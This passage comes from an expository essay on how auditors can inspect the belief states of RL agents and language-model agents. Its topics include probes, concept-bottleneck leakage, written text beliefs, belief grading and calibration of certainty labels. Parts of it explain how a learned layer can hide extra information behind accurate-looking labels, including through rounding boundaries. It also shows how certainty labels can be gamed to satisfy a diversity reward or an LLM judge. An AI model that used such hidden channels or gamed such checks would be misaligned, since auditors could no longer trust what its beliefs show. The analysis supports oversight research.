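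Kuo and colleagues could nevertheless predict the belief accurately from the ordinary agent's 256-unit hidden state. The average error was 0.0051, compared with 0.0645 for the small layer its policy reads, although the results varied a lot between training runs. A probe on the hidden state could therefore have identified the right machine even in an agent that often failed to pull it.

A layer can preserve the belief well and still be of little use to the policy, although Kuo and colleagues argue that a better layer leads to a better policy, and the oracle bandit fits their argument. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) gave every agent a belief represented by particles and varied only the network that compresses it for the policy. In one task, the agent had to visit five survivors who carried radio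 beacons. One type of compressor performed badly when trained on reward alone, but almost perfectly after being trained to reconstruct the belief. The same training helped little when the agent had to find the survivor with the faintest beacon, which required comparing different parts of the belief.

### Transfer to a new task

An agent might cope better with a changed task if its layer contains a belief rather than habits. Kuo and colleagues trained the predictive and ordinary agents on the moving tiger task with 70% hearing accuracy, then tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94 ± 3.82, which they describe as near-optimal, and the ordinary agent's was −25.56 ± 1.80.

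This evidence is weaker than it looks because the ordinary agent had already fallen short at 70%, so some of the gap may have existed before the task changed.

A good return in the new task also doesn't show that the belief is accurate there. Suppose an agent starts from even odds and hears the tiger twice on the same side. A filter built for 70% hearing accuracy gives an 84% probability that the tiger is on that side, but if the accuracy is now 80%, the correct probability is 94%. The agent's training would not have taught it to make this correction. Kuo and colleagues report only returns for this test, so their results don't show which figure the layer was closer to.

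In a second transfer test, the good machine in the oracle bandit was always one of the first five during initial training and one of the other five afterwards. Both agents kept training, and the predictive agent learned the new version faster.

### Removing parts of the training

Kuo and colleagues also removed the KL penalty. In the oracle bandit, the error in predicting the belief from the layer rose from 0.08 to 24.4 hundredths, so the layer had lost much of the information about which machine was good. Yet the error in predicting the layer from the belief hardly changed, going from 2.33 to 2.64. The test needs both directions because a layer that never changed would be perfectly predictable from the belief but tell us nothing about it. In the dynamic bandit with identical machines, however, removing the penalty made the layer easier to predict from the belief.

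Another variant also trained the encoder on the policy's reward, as in the design by Igl and colleagues. This brought no consistent improvement. The error in predicting the belief from the layer fell from 1.77 to 1.16 in the two-armed bandit but rose slightly in several other tasks. Kuo and colleagues conclude that predictive training accounts for most of the benefit. The encoder had already learned to predict rewards, though, so this comparison doesn't show that a layer doesn't need information about reward.

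### Untrained networks also contain the belief

Kuo and colleagues found that, in the two-armed bandit, a flexible network could predict the correct belief with little error from the recurrent hidden states of agents that had not yet been trained. Mikulik and colleagues had found much the same in their own experiments. An untrained agent can't have learned anything about slot machines, so something other than learning must explain the result.

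Mikulik and colleagues suggest a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network gives almost every history its own state. Even a single unit can do this if it halves its old value at each step and adds 1 for heads or 0 for tails. Starting from zero, it ends at 0.75 after heads-heads-tails, 1.25 after heads-tails-heads and 1.5 after tails-heads-heads. All eight sequences of three flips give different values, so a flexible enough map can compute the correct belief about the coin from the value, even though the unit only stores the flips and does no inference.

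A successful readout therefore proves little by itself. The maps in these tests had three layers, so they were much more powerful than the linear probes Hennig and colleagues fitted, but weak probes have the same problem to a lesser degree. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe on a BERT language model with random weights had some success in telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The paper recommends repeating any such analysis on a randomised copy of the network, much as Hennig and colleagues tested their networks before training.

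The reservoir fails when the hidden state has to be predicted from the belief, because the three values above all correspond to the same belief. Trained recurrent states also do badly on this part of the test, including those of the predictive agent. In the two-armed bandit, the error in predicting that agent's 256-unit hidden state from the belief was 0.2137, compared with 0.0081 for its belief layer. Predictive training produced a compact belief in the layer that the policy reads, but the memory behind that layer still contained much more than the belief.

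### Two vectors labelled "mean" and "uncertainty"

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, a small pilot study, relies more heavily on the names of the two learned vectors that its policy takes as input. In the test task, a hidden label is either +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus noise. The agent does not observe the noise level, which varies between episodes. At each step, the agent can wait, for a reward of −0.05, or guess the label, for a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

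The pilot compared this agent with one whose memory had no such labels, over three training runs each. At the noise levels used in training, the unlabelled agent did slightly better, with an average return of 0.924 against 0.919. With more noise than in training, the labelled agent scored 0.650 ± 0.015 and the unlabelled one 0.643 ± 0.011. The 0.007 difference is smaller than the spread of either result, so three runs aren't enough to tell which agent is better.

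None of this tests whether the labels are right. The study's calibration test uses the probabilities implied by the agent's final guess, not the two labelled vectors. No one tried to read a belief from the vectors or compared them with the correct posterior.

Such a comparison would have been easy for the mean and variance of the hidden label. Because the label can only be +1 or −1, its variance is always 1 minus the square of its mean. For example, if the label is +1 with probability 90%, its mean is 0.8 and its variance is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. An auditor could therefore check whether the two vectors agree.

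"Uncertainty" could refer to the noise in the observations as well as to doubt about the label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After one observation of 1.0, the probability that the label is +1 is 88%. After ten observations that average 1.0, it is almost 100%, but the noise is as large as before. A vector that tracked the noise would help the agent decide when to guess, but it would mislead an auditor who took it for doubt about the label.

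In one variant, training also pushed the two vectors towards the mean and variance of the true posterior. This should have made the labels more accurate, at least at the noise levels used in training. Under heavier noise, however, the return fell from 0.650 to 0.634, below that of the unlabelled agent. The drop is too small to show that accurate labels reduce the return, but it is a reason not to treat a high return as evidence of accurate labels.

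Even a correct mean and variance may leave out what the agent needs, as with the robot that could be at either end of a corridor. Gupta and colleagues built a task in which a target hides in one of two pairs of dens, and approaching the wrong pair ends the episode. The two possible beliefs have the same mean and covariance, so a policy that receives only those figures cannot tell which pair is safe.

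### What a label establishes

The name "belief layer" describes what the designer wanted the layer to hold. The agent built by Kuo and colleagues has a more useful guarantee, which is that its policy receives only the belief layer, so any past information the policy uses must pass through at most 16 numbers. An auditor has far less to examine than in a 256-unit hidden state, although the layer can still carry information other than the belief.

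An auditor cannot work out how to read a belief layer's numbers from its name alone. For the tiger problem, the layer consists of two means and two variances, none of which is the probability that the tiger is on the left. Kuo and colleagues had to train another network to convert them, which required correct posteriors as targets. The same requirement limits probes on ordinary recurrent states.

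An auditor can partly get around this problem by using the decoders to predict the next observation from the layer, then checking the predictions against the log. But turning such a prediction into a belief still requires the true observation probabilities, as with the probe for the fund's alarm.

With the exact filter, the fund's auditor could compute each belief from the previous belief and the new observation alone. The auditor cannot do this with the predictive agent's learned layer, which computes each belief from the recurrent hidden state.

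A designer who wants to keep that property can learn the model of the world and use a known algorithm for the filtering. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, propose an agent that estimates the transition and observation probabilities from experience, then updates its belief with a standard particle filter. An auditor with a record of the model and the random draws could recompute every update. Tan and Xu also prove a bound that separates the reward lost through errors in the model from the reward lost through the filter's approximation and through planning. Adding particles reduces the filter's error but doesn't correct a wrong model, such as one in which the alarm works when the real alarm is broken.

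## Can a belief layer carry information that its labels do not show?

Training determines the digits of the numbers in a learned belief layer, which is not true of Tan and Xu's particle filter. Some digits in a learned layer may therefore depend on past events unrelated to the label. This leakage can occur even when the layer's numbers are nearly correct.

### Two numbers that both read as 70%

Suppose a recurrent network replaces the fund's filter, and the policy's only input is a belief layer with one number, labelled P(stressed). At the start of each month, the fund also receives a notice of that month's hedging cost, which is either zero, as before, or 3 per step. The two costs are equally likely and unrelated to the regime. The notice comes only once a month, so the agent has to remember it.

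The expected payoff of holding the asset is still $1-5b$. The fund should therefore hold below a belief of 0.2 when hedging is free, and below 0.8 when it costs 3. If the alarms so far justify a belief of exactly 0.70, the fund should hedge in a free month and hold in an expensive one, but an accurate layer gives the policy the same number in both. The policy's best option is then to always hedge, for an average of −1.5 per step.

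If the layer instead outputs 0.70 in free months and 0.72 in expensive ones, the policy can learn to hedge at 0.70 and hold at 0.72, which raises its average to −1.25. An auditor reads both numbers as "about 70%". Even an auditor who recomputes the exact posterior finds an error of at most two percentage points, which looks like ordinary approximation error. The fund's actions are a better clue, because it takes the riskier action when the stated risk is slightly higher.

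Nothing here requires intent. Joint training, in which one objective combines reward with the accuracy of the belief, is enough:

1. The recurrent hidden state keeps a trace of the notice, as even untrained networks do with their inputs.
2. By chance, a little of that trace reaches the layer, which outputs 0.700 in one kind of month and 0.701 in the other.
3. The policy tries both actions and earns slightly more when it holds at the higher number. The reward gradient then widens the gap and makes the policy more sensitive to it.
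4. The accuracy objective pushes back, but weakly. Under the usual logarithmic loss, outputting 0.72 instead of 0.70 costs about 0.001, and only in expensive months, while the gain in reward averages 0.25 per step.

The designer would have to weight accuracy about 500 times as heavily as reward to remove the net benefit of this gap. Even at that weight, a smaller gap would still have a net benefit, because halving the gap cuts the penalty to a quarter but leaves the reward unchanged as long as the policy can detect the difference.

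The code needs values that exact beliefs never take, because the policy can't tell a 0.72 that carries leaked information from a 0.72 that is a real belief. The fund's market has many such values. Two steps after a belief of 0.10, the exact belief can only be about 0.04, 0.17, 0.27 or 0.65, so the numbers in between can carry other information.

### Measuring the extra information

*Conditional mutual information* expresses the problem exactly:

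$$I(\text{history};\text{layer}\mid\text{belief}) = H(\text{layer}\mid\text{belief}) - H(\text{layer}\mid\text{belief},\text{history}),$$

where "belief" is the exact posterior and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. It is zero when the layer tells nothing about the past beyond the belief. In the example, someone who knows that the exact belief is 0.70 still has even odds on whether the layer's value is 0.70 or 0.72, which is one bit of uncertainty. The history settles it, so the layer leaks one bit.

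A score of zero shows only that a layer is *minimal*, the term that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses for a representation with no information beyond the quantity of interest. The layer can still be inaccurate, since one that always output $1-b$ would also score zero.

Estimating this leakage is hard, even for an auditor who can compute the exact belief. Twenty steps of alarms and silences allow about a million histories, few of which lead to exactly the same belief. The auditor therefore has to group similar beliefs, and a group that runs from 0.65 to 0.75 contains real differences in belief that look like leakage. An estimator such as MINE gives only a lower bound, so it can miss a code that its scoring network fails to learn. A difference of one part in a billion also counts as a full bit, even if no policy could use it. The auditor has to decide how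 small a difference matters, for example by adding a known amount of noise to the layer before measuring.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem by considering only one outcome. One classifier learns to predict the outcome from the correct values of the labelled quantities, and another learns to predict it from those values plus the layer. The second classifier's improvement in logarithmic loss estimates the leakage. For the fund, an auditor could try to predict the price of hedging. The exact belief alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about the price, and adding the layer removes it. But the auditor would first have to suspect that the price mattered.

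On synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, the estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell. But their size and stability depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information.

### Evidence from concept bottleneck models

Most experiments on leakage concern *concept bottleneck models*, which are classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "black wings", and then use those concepts to predict a label, such as a bird's species. A *soft* model passes the probability of each concept to the second step, while a *hard* one passes only a yes or no for each.

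In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built an extreme case from images of handwritten digits. The models had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Every 4 and 5 was removed from the data, so the correct answer to both concepts was always no, and guessing odd or even would score 50%. The soft model scored 69%. Its concept part had been trained first, without reference to odd or even, so joint training isn't necessary for leakage. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much the image looks like a 4, and the second network learned to use such differences to tell odd from even.

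*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested soft and hard models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. The concept score below counts an image only if the model gets all 112 concepts right. The weight is how much concept accuracy counts relative to species accuracy.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
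| Soft, two parts trained independently | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted in light of earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The fourth row's labels are plainly wrong, since the model almost never gets the concepts right but still identifies four birds in five. The third row should worry an auditor more, because lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 added seven points of species accuracy and left concept accuracy unchanged. A check on the concepts would not have revealed that the layer now held more information about the species. Havasi and colleagues revealed this kind of leak by replacing the jointly trained soft models' predicted concepts with the true ones. Species accuracy fell because the replacement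 erased the leaked information.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do. The plain bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. Each of these scores comes from a single training run, so the ranking is tentative. The fourth design scored only 0.002, but this is not reassuring because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the information bypasses the concept layer instead of leaking through it.

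### Missing regimes

The fund's layer leaks because its list of hidden conditions omits the price of hedging. If the designer added an output for that price, it and P(stressed) would together be a sufficient statistic, and an exact layer could gain nothing by encoding more. Without that output, the best policy using P(stressed) alone earns 0.25 per step less than the leaking one, so optimizing for reward favors the leak.

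Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the label is yes if at least two are true. With only two of the facts, a model can reach an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of at most 0.875. A jointly trained soft model with outputs for only those two reached 0.999. Each output still predicted its own fact well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, but each also predicted the third fact with an AUC of about 0.75, so the outputs carried information that their labels did not show.

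A complete list of concepts makes leakage less likely but does not rule it out. Havasi and colleagues' soft models leaked even though their list of bird concepts was complete. The concept predictor treated each concept separately, so it could not represent that some combinations never occur, and leakage made up for this. If a belief layer approximates the posterior badly, training could similarly cause it to leak information to the policy.

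Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is often necessary, because designers rarely know every relevant concept in advance and a strict bottleneck that lacks one will predict badly. He also argues that leakage does little harm to explanation, because with an incomplete concept list even a model that does not leak can't fully explain its predictions. Here he seems to confuse explaining the model's prediction with explaining the true outcome. A strict model with no concept for hedging prices will make poor decisions, but an auditor can trace each of them to the displayed belief, and that is worth losing some reward.

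His stronger point is that leakage can be benign if correcting the concepts still improves the predictions, and that training can encourage this. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested this on the bird photographs. They used 80 sets of 50 concepts and gave each model an extra, unlabelled pathway. Corrections tended to do more harm when the concepts explained less about the species. When models were trained to predict well after all 50 corrections, correcting everything was safe on average, but in 91% of the sampled orders of correction, predictions were still worse than at the start at some point before the last correction. Adding a penalty for such steps cut this to 51% with almost no loss of accuracy, so an auditor who corrects only a few numbers still can't count on a better prediction.

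### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Few studies seem to have tested reinforcement-learning policies for leakage, although several build policies that leakage could affect. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains a concept layer on the sum of a reward objective and a weighted concept objective, the same arrangement that produces the leak in the constructed example. *Prism* (2026) overrides the concept assigned to a position in the board game Go and counts how often the move changes. In the median position, 80% of the alternative concepts changed the move. This shows that the policy uses the concepts, but the test doesn't measure what other information they carry.

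The closest case to a belief layer is the agent that Lanier, Xu and colleagues describe in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. It predicts the true state, such as the position and speed of a cart, from a short sequence of images, and its policy acts on the prediction. They train the predictor and policy jointly and judge interpretability by the error in the predicted state. In one version of the cart task, the mean squared error was 0.05, compared with 805 for an ordinary agent's unlabelled vector. The 805 means little, because ordinary training doesn't make that vector use the same units or order as the state, and a probe might have recovered the state from it. The 0.05 doesn't rule out leakage, since the fund's leaking layer has a mean squared error of only 0.0002.

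### Remedies and what they cost

If reward trains only the policy, it can't shape a code in the belief layer. Lanier and colleagues tried this by training the state predictor first and then freezing it. This usually performed worse than joint training, although it matched joint training in one task with continuous actions and beat it in one setting of another. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) instead train the concept part on labelled examples, freeze it while reward trains the policy, then collect new examples from the improved policy and repeat. They report no loss of performance in five environments. Perhaps much of the loss from freezing occurs because the predictor has seen only the situations an early policy reached. Kuo and colleagues found that training their encoder on reward brought no consistent benefit, which also suggests that the loss can be small.

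Freezing a layer does not stop a policy from learning to exploit whatever the layer happens to contain, as the missing 4s and 5s show. A designer could prevent this by training the policy on correct values and attaching the learned layer afterwards, but the policy would then have no practice with the layer's errors. When Lanier and colleagues trained policies on true states in this way, the policies nearly always performed poorly.

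Rounding the fund's layer to the nearest 10% turns both 0.70 and 0.72 into 0.7 and closes the leak. Hard values have a similar effect in concept models. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that hard values brought accuracy back to about 50% on tasks whose concepts carried no information about the label. The loss of useful accuracy can be small. In Park's tests (*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026), moving from soft to hard values lowered label accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on the birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on a set of everyday images with 100 classes.

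Those losses don't carry over to beliefs. A concept is either present or absent, so its probability can be discarded, but a belief consists of probabilities. Hard models typically draw yes-or-no values at random from the predicted probabilities. If the fund drew a regime from its 35.3% belief in stress and hedged only when the draw was "stressed", it would lose about 0.5 per step on average compared with always hedging, which is the best choice at that belief when the hedge is free. Rounding the probabilities does less harm, but it can still lead to a worse choice near a threshold. Rounding the fund's 16.8% to 20% makes holding and hedging look equally good, although hedging would lose 0.16 compared with holding.

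Rounding beliefs to one decimal place may also fail to remove all the hidden information. When the exact belief is 0.65, outputs of 0.64 and 0.66 round to 0.6 and 0.7, so a network that keeps training with rounding in place could learn to encode information by choosing which side of a rounding boundary its output falls on. The eleven possible values can still carry up to about 3.5 bits at each step.

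**Replacing the layer with the exact posterior** is mainly a test. The auditor feeds the policy the correct belief instead of the layer's output and measures how much the return falls. In the example, the policy then receives 0.70 every month and always hedges, and its average return falls from −1.25 to −1.5. A policy that has adapted to a slightly biased layer may do worse with correct numbers, so the auditor also retrains the policy on the exact posterior. If the return recovers, the policy only needed to adjust. If it doesn't, the original policy probably relied on information outside the belief.

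The auditor can sometimes detect a leak without doing the replacement. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that any predictor could reach from the true concepts. Likewise, no policy that knows only the fund's exact belief can average more than −1.5 here, so an average of −1.25 shows a leak. But this test misses policies that use leaked information too poorly to beat the limit.

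**Removing routes around the layer.** These tests examine only the belief layer, so they miss information that reaches the policy another way. Lanier and colleagues offer a version of their agent with a few extra unlabelled inputs, trained on reward alone. In most tasks these inputs added little and could be removed with little loss, but in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock its way up a hill, two extra inputs clearly helped. Other routes are less obvious. If the fund's policy receives as input whether it holds the asset, that position can serve as a memory of the notice, even with a perfect belief layer.

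Havasi and colleagues keep such a route as an explicit side-channel, which holds unnamed yes-or-no values next to the named concepts. A small separate network can replace those values with a guess based on the named concepts alone. The operator can then run the model with or without the side-channel, and the difference in performance shows how much the named concepts leave out. If the difference is large, the fund would have reason to look for a missing condition and add it to the layer under its own name.

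## Are the written beliefs of language-model agents easier to inspect?

A language-model agent's memory can be a *written belief*, a text summary of what it takes to be true, which it passes on in place of the full history. To track a new condition, the agent only has to write another sentence, such as "hedging costs 3 per step this month", whereas the fund's designer has to add an output to the belief layer and retrain it. An auditor can read the text without a probe or a fixed list of labels, so written beliefs do well on the meaning check. But a clear summary can still be false or omit something the agent learned ten steps earlier.

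### One call to update, another to act

Most language-model agents keep their whole history in the *context*, the text that the model receives each time it runs. The history grows with every step, which makes long tasks expensive. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, replace it with a written belief and call the model twice per step:

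1. The model receives the task instructions, the old belief, the last action and the resulting observation, and writes a new belief.
2. The model receives the instructions and the new belief, without the history, and chooses an action.

These are the state estimator and the policy from classical control, with a language model in both roles. One of the test tasks is Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word. In one example the word is GUARD, and the agent's belief rules out C, O, N and Y and places R anywhere but second. The agent guesses STARE and learns that S, T and E are absent and that A and R are in the right places. The new belief rules out all seven absent letters and puts A third and R fourth.

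As with the exact filter, an auditor can check this update using only the old belief, the guess and the feedback. However, no formula produced the text, so the auditor can't recompute it and has to judge whether it follows from those inputs.

Separating the two calls also keeps facts apart from plans. The prompt that Lidayan and colleagues use in training forbids any mention of future actions in the belief. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single call to produce one block of text that both summarises the past and reasons about what to do next. The agent deletes older blocks, so this mixture becomes its memory, and training rewards only success at the task. If an auditor reads in such a block that a document answers question three, they may not be able to tell whether the agent has seen the answer or only expects to find it.

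They compared the two designs on a task in which the agent searches a database to answer up to 16 questions. MEM1's blocks were much longer because they included the reasoning behind earlier conclusions. When trained with a penalty on the longest belief in each run, the two-call agent scored 40% higher than MEM1 at 16 questions and used a third less memory. It also performed nearly as well as an agent with the full history. However, an auditor reading the shorter text can see what the agent concluded but not why.

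### Finding the mistake in the text

Before training any models, Lidayan and colleagues tested three that were strong at the time but have since been overtaken. The models played five games: Wordle, Mastermind, Twenty Questions, guessing a city, and diagnosing a customer's faulty product. In each model's worst game, acting on beliefs alone instead of the full history cut the success rate by 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each game had only 40 rounds, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and Gemini's loss may be partly noise.

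By reading the beliefs, the researchers traced many of the failures to facts the model had omitted, updates it had reasoned through incorrectly, and past events it had invented. In one example, from the game Mastermind, the agent had to find the four-digit code 4518. R1's belief listed twelve possible codes, all starting with 45, followed by one of 1, 2 or 3 and one of 7 or 8 in either order. It guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and that the other was not in the code. Three of the twelve codes fit this feedback, 4518, 4527 and 4537, but R1 kept only 4527 and 4537. In its reasoning, it cited feedback on an earlier guess that it had never made and concluded that the last digit had to be 7.

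An auditor can find this mistake without knowing the code or any earlier guess. All codes are equally likely at the start and the feedback has no noise, so a correct belief gives equal probability to every code that fits the feedback. The true code should have had probability one third, but R1 gave it zero. The agent can recover only if later feedback contradicts the belief, and by then it may have too few guesses left.

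Reading a belief doesn't always show where an error came from. In one round of Twenty Questions, the answer was "waistcoat". After fifteen questions, R1's belief described a strapless bridal top, and Gemini's described a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo. Gemini's belief listed the answers it had received one by one, including that the item has short sleeves. Those answers came from GPT-4o-mini, so Gemini may have updated correctly on a false answer. R1's shorter summary mixes answers with inferences, which makes it harder to tell whether R1 or GPT-4o-mini was at fault. But Gemini's beliefs in this game were longer than the history they replaced.

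Lidayan and colleagues also tested agents that wrote a belief and kept the history. Where beliefs alone had caused a clear loss, the agents generally did better with both. But R1 tended to ignore the belief and work out the position again from the history. When it did, the policy wasn't relying on the written belief, so this version fails the completeness check. Even without the history, an agent's action may not follow from its belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures this mismatch using beliefs decoded from activations.

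### Rewarding better beliefs

Training on task success gives little guidance about beliefs, because one reward at the end of a long run doesn't show which belief update went wrong. Lidayan and colleagues therefore add *belief grading*. At each belief update in a training run, the model writes an alternative belief from the same inputs. A grader scores both versions, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely. If a belief scores badly enough, grading stops for the rest of that run so that it doesn't penalize later beliefs for an earlier error.

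The first test used a combination lock with three different digits. After each guess, the agent learns whether each digit is in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent. The grader computes which digits are still possible in each position and gives full marks only if the written belief implies the same lists. With the smaller of two models, an agent with the full history made 9.7 wrong guesses on average. An agent with written beliefs made 10.8 without grading and 9.0 with it.

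Even this strict grader can miss an omission. Suppose the agent guesses 0-6-1 and learns that 6 is in the code but not in the middle, and that 0 and 1 are absent. It then guesses 2-8-3 and learns that 8 is in the middle and that 2 and 3 are absent. The 6 must be first or last, which leaves eight possible codes. A belief that doesn't mention that 6 is in the code allows twenty codes, but it still gets full marks because the possible digits for each position are the same.

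For tasks without a known correct belief, the grader measures how well the model can reconstruct the latest observation from the belief:

$$\text{grade} = \log \pi(o_t \mid b_t, a_t, b_{t+1}).$$

Here $b_t$ is the old belief, $b_{t+1}$ the new one, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the observation, and $\pi$ the probability that the language model assigns. A new belief gets a high grade if it makes the observation easy to predict. In the experiment, the agent had to ask a simulated user about a vaguely described programming task and then submit code, which was checked against ten hidden tests.

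Lidayan and colleagues say that grading cut the gap to the full-history agent from 21% to 8%. Those two figures seem to mix different measures:

| Agent | Tests passed | Tasks with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.9% | 39.3% |
| Written beliefs, no grading | 45.5% | 31.4% |
| Written beliefs, with grading | 47.9% | 35.6% |

Grading reduced the gap relative to the full-history agent from 12% to 8% for tests passed and from 20% to 9% for tasks with all tests passed. It also halved the number of training steps needed. The improvement in tasks with all tests passed is real, but the 2.4-point gain in tests passed is small and not much larger than its standard error.

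This grade rewards beliefs that keep the evidence. A belief that copies the user's reply word for word would score very well, and the graded beliefs were in fact longer. The grade does much less to discourage invented memories. If the model would write the same false claim whatever the user replied, that claim makes the reply neither easier nor harder to predict, so it should have little effect on the grade.

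In *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead reward memories that reduce the model's uncertainty about its task. They ask the model, given only its memory, how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing, then measure how uncertain it is about each *token*, or word fragment, of its answer. In their tests, larger falls in uncertainty were associated with better final answers, and training with this reward raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.2% on questions about texts of about 3.5 million tokens. The weakness for an auditor is that a false belief can also reduce uncertainty. R1's false Mastermind belief left two possible codes where a correct one would have left three, so it would probably have made the model less uncertain. The final task reward discourages such errors, but only at the end of the run.

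### Claims with certainty labels

Ordinary prose often leaves out how sure the agent is. Singh, Khan and colleagues (May 2026) go further in *Agent-BRACE*, objecting that text summaries reduce a belief to a single best guess, which is too strong because R1's Mastermind belief listed twelve codes. In their design, one model writes a list of separate claims and labels each one confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. A second model chooses the action. In a text game, the first model might write that the south exit is "confirmed" to be open and that the cookbook's location is "unknown".

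The prompt ties each label to a kind of evidence. "Confirmed" means the agent observed the fact this turn. "Almost certain" means the agent observed it earlier and nothing has contradicted it since. An auditor therefore learns something about where a claim came from as well as how sure the agent is. The prompt also requires claims about the agent's location, possessions and progress, and about known exits and relevant objects, so some omissions are easy to spot.

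The policy receives the belief and the latest observation. The belief is its only access to earlier steps, but an auditor still has to read both texts, because the action may depend on a detail in the observation that the belief omits.

Training rewards the belief model for four things, with equal weight:

- *Tracking*: the belief includes the new facts and drops claims that the observation contradicts.
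- *Correctness*: the claims match the true state of the game. A true claim with the wrong label earns half credit.
- *Diversity*: the labels are spread evenly over the seven options.
- *Success*: the agent completes the task.

A belief in the wrong format earns nothing at all. Another language model judges tracking and correctness.

The diversity reward is meant to stop the model from using one label for everything, but it can also reward wrong labels. Suppose the agent has just observed all ten facts in its belief. If it labels all ten "confirmed", it scores 1 for correctness and 0 for diversity. If it gives four of them four different weaker labels, correctness falls to 0.8 and diversity rises to 0.63, so the total rises from 1 to 1.43.

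Singh and colleagues trained agents on one kind of text game and tested them on that kind and two others. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the agent with written beliefs completed 72.8% of games on average, compared with 58.3% for an agent that used the full history and trained on task success. With Qwen3-4B, the figures were 79.3% and 74.0%. The labels seem to help the policy, because cutting the seven options to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered the average by 4.5 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 14 with Qwen3-4B. But in the cooking game, the Qwen3-4B agent with written beliefs completed 69.0%, compared with 75.5% for the one with the full history.

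### How accurate are the labels?

To test calibration, Singh and colleagues converted the labels into probabilities, such as 1 for "confirmed", 0.5 for "possible" and 0 for "unknown", and computed the Brier score, for which lower is better. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 at step 14. An agent that gave every claim a probability of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the tested agent's score at every step. Singh and colleagues mistakenly describe 0.28 as well below the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

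Converting "unknown" to a probability of zero probably explains most of this. The prompt defines the label as having no evidence, whereas a probability of zero means certainty that the claim is false. The judge found 68% of "unknown" claims true in early steps and 54% in late ones. Each true claim adds the maximum error of 1, so these claims scored 0.68 and 0.54 on average. At a probability of 50%, they would have scored 0.25.

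A rough calculation supports this explanation. At the end, 52% of claims were "confirmed", and at least 95% of those were true, so they added almost nothing to the score. For the overall score to be 0.28, the other 48% must have averaged about 0.53, close to the score for "unknown" claims.

The strongest labels are therefore more useful to an auditor than the Brier score alone suggests. The judge rated more than nine in ten claims labeled "confirmed" or "almost certain" as true. Claims with weaker labels were true more often than their labels implied, possibly in part because of the diversity reward. However, the same judge model also supplied the training rewards, so some of the apparent accuracy could come from learning to satisfy it.

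### Does task reward keep beliefs true?

If an agent needed true beliefs to succeed, a designer could reward success and leave the beliefs alone. Singh and colleagues tested several versions of the training, with these average success rates:

| Training of the belief model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Task success only | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| All rewards except tracking and correctness | not tested | 75.3% |
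| No reinforcement learning for the belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |

When task success was the only reward, the average fell by 1.5 points on one model and by 18.5 on the other. The larger drop doesn't show that success depends on true beliefs, because that version also removed the rewards for format and diversity. Removing only the two rewards for truth lowered the average by 4 points, though success in the cooking game rose from 69% to 82%.

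These figures measure success rather than the number of false claims in each version, but they do show that a designer can't infer true beliefs from good results. Removing the reward for truth barely changed the smaller model's success rate. An agent can complete a game while wrongly recording an exit it never uses, and the task reward gives it no incentive to correct the record. An auditor may later need that record to be accurate, for example to predict what the agent would do in a different task.

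Training beliefs on success also makes leakage more likely, because the wording and order of claims can carry information that the sentences don't state. Designers do it anyway because it improves performance. When reinforcement learning improved only the policy and left the belief model unchanged, average success was more than 20 points lower (last row of the table). The practical choice is therefore to reward both success and truth, and to check truth separately.

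### Checking claims against the evidence

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) adds such a check while the agent is working. Its method, Progression of States, requires no training. The agent keeps a structured record of objects, their conditions and the relations between them. Each condition or relation has a source, a confidence level and, where available, supporting evidence. The record also lists what the agent still has to find out and do.

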